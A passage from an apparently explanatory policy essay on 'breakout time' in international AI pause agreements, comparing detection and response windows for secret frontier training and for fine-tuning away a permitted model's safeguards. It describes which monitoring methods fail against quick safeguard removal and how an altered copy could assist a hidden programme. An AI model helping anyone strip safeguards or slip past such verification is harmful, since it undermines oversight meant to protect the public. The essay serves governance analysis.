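Faster detection does not shorten the response time R. With hourly checks and a nine-hour removal time, governments would have at least eight hours to respond, but OpenAI took three to nine days to shut down its own models.

The agreement could make the first response automatic on declared machines. The IAEA has systems that compare an operator's declaration with instrument data before the operator takes an irreversible step, such as welding shut a container of used fuel. Similarly, chips could block any weights whose hash was not on the approved list. That would cut R to seconds, but a false alarm could take a hospital's or a bank's AI service offline, and a faulty list could stop every server at once.

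An automatic lock would not restrain a government that openly left the agreement, because its engineers could remove the lock or move the weights to other chips. Other governments would know immediately, but would still need days or months to agree on a response. The faster warning would mainly give them better evidence and more time to prepare for a model without safeguards.

### What is feasible now

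Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they discuss need years of research. One exception is a secure processor that could be added to existing chips to monitor what they do. In November 2024, they thought it could be designed and tested in less than two years if someone did the work.

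Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by the cooperation they require. Five, including satellite images and customs data, need no consent from the suspected country, and Wasil and colleagues consider these a valuable starting point. Three need inspectors on site, and two need changes to the chips. They note that nobody has yet established how well some of the chip-based methods work in practice.

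Baker is the most optimistic, estimating that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear equivalent or less. He recommends developing secure ways to inspect AI chips without exposing private data. He would start with a limited system and extend it when governments are willing, as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

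All three reports focus on training runs and data centres far larger than anything needed to remove a model's safeguards. Scher and Thiergart call 5,000 chips a small-to-medium amount, which is about 20 times the 256 assumed earlier for a model with a trillion weights. The reports' optimistic conclusions about detecting large projects therefore don't apply to detecting a quick alteration of an existing model. Hashes are ready to use for this today, attestation and recomputation could plausibly cover cooperative operators within a few years, and no method reliably finds a private copy.

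None of this applies once a developer publishes the weights, because there is no list of machines that should attest, no operator to keep records and no way to require an evaluation before somebody runs an altered version. A user can still check a hash to confirm that a download is the original, and a website that hosts models could use hashes to label exact copies. But a mismatch shows only that the file is different, not that anyone has removed the model's safeguards. If a developer intends to publish a model, the last useful time to test it is before release.

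## Breakout time for building dangerous AI

Breakout time can also measure how long a violator would need to advance from the AI that an agreement permits to a prohibited capability.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term in this way. In one of its scenarios, the United States and China threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The threats deter both sides only if each can detect dangerous development and respond before the other breaks out, which is the condition D + R < B again. The agenda also lists, as separate questions, how long it would take to make advanced chips in secret and to build a hidden data centre. An estimate of breakout time therefore has to state what the violator already has.

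### A pause defined by time

An agreement to pause AI development needs a limit. It could freeze each company at its present level, ban a particular dangerous capability, or cap the number of chips a company may hold. A proposal published online in September 2026 would define the limit by time instead. It would permit an AI only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to build dangerous AI. The proposal defines dangerous AI as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack.

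The argument for this design is that today's models help researchers build the next ones. A model that is harmless itself might still speed up research enough for a violator to build a dangerous one before anyone noticed.

The proposed minimum for the true breakout time is one year, an admittedly somewhat arbitrary figure meant to give slow institutions time to react. The target for the estimated breakout time is longer because forecasts of AI progress are poor. If an estimate is three times too long, a three-year target still leaves one year, while a one-year target leaves four months. If governments need six months to respond, a true breakout time of three years leaves 30 months for detection, and one random check every ten months gives a 95% chance of detection. A breakout time of one year would require a check every two months for the same chance, and a breakout time of four months would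 leave no time for detection.

Negotiators could lengthen breakout time mainly by limiting chips, which would slow a violator's research, and by limiting the strength of permitted models, which would make the violator start further back. The Iran deal similarly limited centrifuges and enrichment. A stronger model with a given cap on chips might allow the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice the cap. The author thinks AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, so reaching the target breakout time would mean undoing some progress. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of the most capable models, including GPT-6. The limits would keep changing. The body overseeing the pause could withdraw the strongest permitted model if somebody leaked a much more efficient training method, or cut the cap on chips if somebody published a model above the limit.

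The nuclear comparison is weak in places. Progress in AI speeds up further progress, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a state enrich the other half. Iran also had no bomb when it signed its nuclear deal, but large stocks of AI chips already exist and nobody monitors them well. However, new AI chips are easier to control than centrifuges, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while centrifuge parts have suppliers in several countries. ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, and each costs $200–400 million.

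Partly enriched uranium also needs much less further work than its enrichment level suggests, so the first contrast is somewhat overstated. The more important difference is that engineers can calculate the remaining work from the enrichment level, while nobody can make such a calculation for an AI model.

### How a follower catches up

The September proposal doesn't include a method for calculating breakout time. Gan calculates a related quantity for a pause like the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's example, both countries stop when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering and the other country is six months behind. The follower then secretly resumes, and Gan calculates how long it takes to catch up with the leader.

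The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the gap is G, the follower's own research covers a constant distance a each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, catching up takes

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

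Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, so it advances 16.7 points a month. Suppose also that 13.3 of those points come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. Once the follower has closed half the gap, diffusion supplies only 6.6 points a month, and its total progress falls to 10 points a month. Near the end, it advances little more than the 3.4 points a month from its own research. Catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

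People often estimate how long a pause could last from the leader's lead over its nearest competitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind a paused leader catches up in six months if it relies entirely on its own research, but takes twice as long if it gets most of its progress from the leader.

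### Why the time shrinks during a pause

In Gan's example, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research gets twice as fast each year, but diffusion doesn't speed up. In the simple example above, doubling the follower's own research to 6.8 points a month cuts the catch-up time to 8.2 months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

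A detection system that was fast enough at the start of the pause can therefore become too slow, even if neither country has cheated and the gap between them is the same. If detection takes ten months, cheating that began on the first day of the pause would be detected two months before the follower could overtake the leader. If the cheating began a year later, the follower would overtake before it was detected.

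As the window shrinks, deterring a violation takes more monitoring. At Gan's baseline price, the most monitoring that the two countries will pay for is enough only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, so they can support cooperation through month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months is enough, and they can support cooperation through month 31.8. The example's range ends there because the planned 36-month pause would expire before a later violator could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't support an agreement even at the start. A two-month delay in responding moves the baseline date from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

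In this model, the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so a pause that also froze the stock of chips would keep it at 12 months. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a commentary on the AI Futures Project's scenario, calls computing power that accumulates during a pause "dry tinder" because it could make later progress faster and more dangerous. Preventing leaks would also help. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens Gan's initial catch-up time to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months.

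### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents his results as illustrations, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project, and he chose a diffusion rate to fit them. The growth of computing power is also his assumption, as are the payoffs and monitoring price discussed earlier.

Some of these choices change the dates a lot. Gan fixes the time available to respond to cheating by the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, the limit can move from month 18.9 to month 12.4. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short to support any agreement at his baseline price. The United States and China might be closer to this case than to his main example.

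His definition of success for the violator is also debatable. He treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, whatever happens next. But in his own example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach the final milestone (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field), in month 39.6. If reaching that milestone first is what matters, the follower's head start would not be decisive.

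### From permitted to dangerous AI

Gan mainly estimates how long a follower would take to reach a level the leader already has, while the September proposal's breakout time ends at dangerous capability. His equations can also estimate the time to dangerous capability, with the final milestone as the danger point. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get there from automated engineering, about 15 for the first half of the distance and three for the second. Progress speeds up because computing power keeps growing and better AI makes research faster. This supports the proposal's case for stopping early, though the acceleration is assumed rather than measured.

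The table compares the two clocks. The last column applies Gan's equations to a case he does not report, in which a secret programme has 1% of the computing power and would do research at a tenth of the speed.

| Time into the pause | Follower catches the paused leader | Full-speed programme reaches the final milestone | Programme with 1% of the computing power reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 51 months |
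| 1 year | 8.6 months | 11.2 months | 40 months |
| 2 years | 5.7 months | 6.5 months | 30 months |

A violator could hardly run a full-speed programme while inspectors were watching its data centres, so the last column is more realistic if inspectors can find most of the chips. The breakout time in that column stays within the two-to-three-year target even after two years. This estimate also assumes that the hidden stock keeps doubling, which inspectors might prevent. But if the violator hides 10% of the computing power instead of 1%, the breakout time falls to 33 months at the start and 15 months after two years. Counting chips is much more useful here than it was for safeguard removal, because only a large undercount would make the breakout time dangerously short.

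### What open-weight models already allow

Deleting the most capable closed models would set a violator back no further than the best open-weight model, since anyone may have a copy. The capability gap between the closed models and that open-weight model therefore limits how much breakout time negotiators can gain by deleting weights.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

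The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some private testers may have used degraded versions of the open models. Doubling Epoch's four-month figure would give a lag of eight months. None of these tests measures how much a model would help someone build dangerous AI, which people planning a pause would need to know.

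Even eight months is short compared with the September proposal's two-year minimum. If full self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, starting again from the best open-weight model would add four to eight months, making the total 16 to 32 months. Deleting the leading closed models would therefore reach two years only if the more optimistic figures were right. Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the time, and they would have to tighten whenever somebody published a better model.

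*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges that deletion is also hard to verify. It adds that if AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited computing power. In that case, a secretly kept copy would be valuable to a violator.

### Timing construction and training

Forecasts of AI progress are the weakest part of these estimates, so it makes sense to time something easier to observe. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) bases the notice a country should give before leaving an agreement on how long a data centre takes to build. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which would give members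 time to leave and resume development before the outsider could catch up.

The estimate is based on a real building, which makes it firmer than a forecast of AI capability. But it covers only one stage, and Finke warns that construction could get faster, especially if the agreement restricts smaller data centres. A four-month notice period also seems short for a pause meant to keep danger years away, because a member could leave openly and resume development four months later, whether or not the others had agreed on a response.

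Scher and colleagues propose limits that imply breakout times, though they don't estimate any directly. They would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit groups of more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take 29 days, and one of 10,000 would take three days.

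Most of the warning therefore has to come while a violator is acquiring chips and finding a place to run them. Once it has a large cluster, the training run may finish before governments can respond. A training run of 10^24 operations wouldn't necessarily produce dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and some existing models already exceed it. They expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at that scale more capable, so the same limit would protect less over time.

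### Two clocks in one agreement

Suppose two states agree to the limits that Scher and colleagues propose and also require every permitted model to keep its safeguards. A developer sets out to break both rules, starting a secret programme to build more capable AI and, on the same morning, beginning to fine-tune a copy of an approved model. The table uses Gan's illustrative times at the start of a pause for the first violation and the nine-hour estimate from earlier for the second. Governments need six months to respond to either.

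| | Building prohibited AI | Altering a permitted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the violator needs | A large stock of chips, researchers and a starting model | Finished weights, suitable data and a few chips |
| Breakout time | 18 months at full speed, 51 months with 1% of the computing power | 9 hours on one chip |
| Response window | 12 to 45 months | None |
| Random checks for 95% detection | One every 4 to 15 months | No schedule works |
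| Best chance of detection | Chip purchases, construction and electricity use | An informant, or an altered model on a declared machine |

Inspectors who visited three times a year could expect to find the first violation in time, if each visit had a good chance of uncovering the hidden programme. Those visits wouldn't help with the second violation, because the altered model would be ready that evening. The training limits wouldn't help either, because even the highest earlier estimate for altering a trillion-weight model, 1.8 × 10^21 operations, is less than a fifth of the monitoring threshold.

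*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that large training runs may be relatively easy to sabotage, but that other countries may get no early warning if a small amount of further training on an existing model is enough to build dangerous AI.

Being able to remove a model's safeguards quickly can also shorten the time a developer needs to build dangerous AI. The same agenda suggests making existing AI less useful for dangerous AI development by training it to refuse such work or by removing the relevant knowledge. If the developer can remove the refusals in nine hours, it can use the altered copy as a research assistant for the rest of its secret programme. If negotiators set an 18-month margin on the assumption that the permitted model would refuse to help, the true margin could be much shorter. They would have to estimate breakout time from what the permitted models can do without their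 safeguards.
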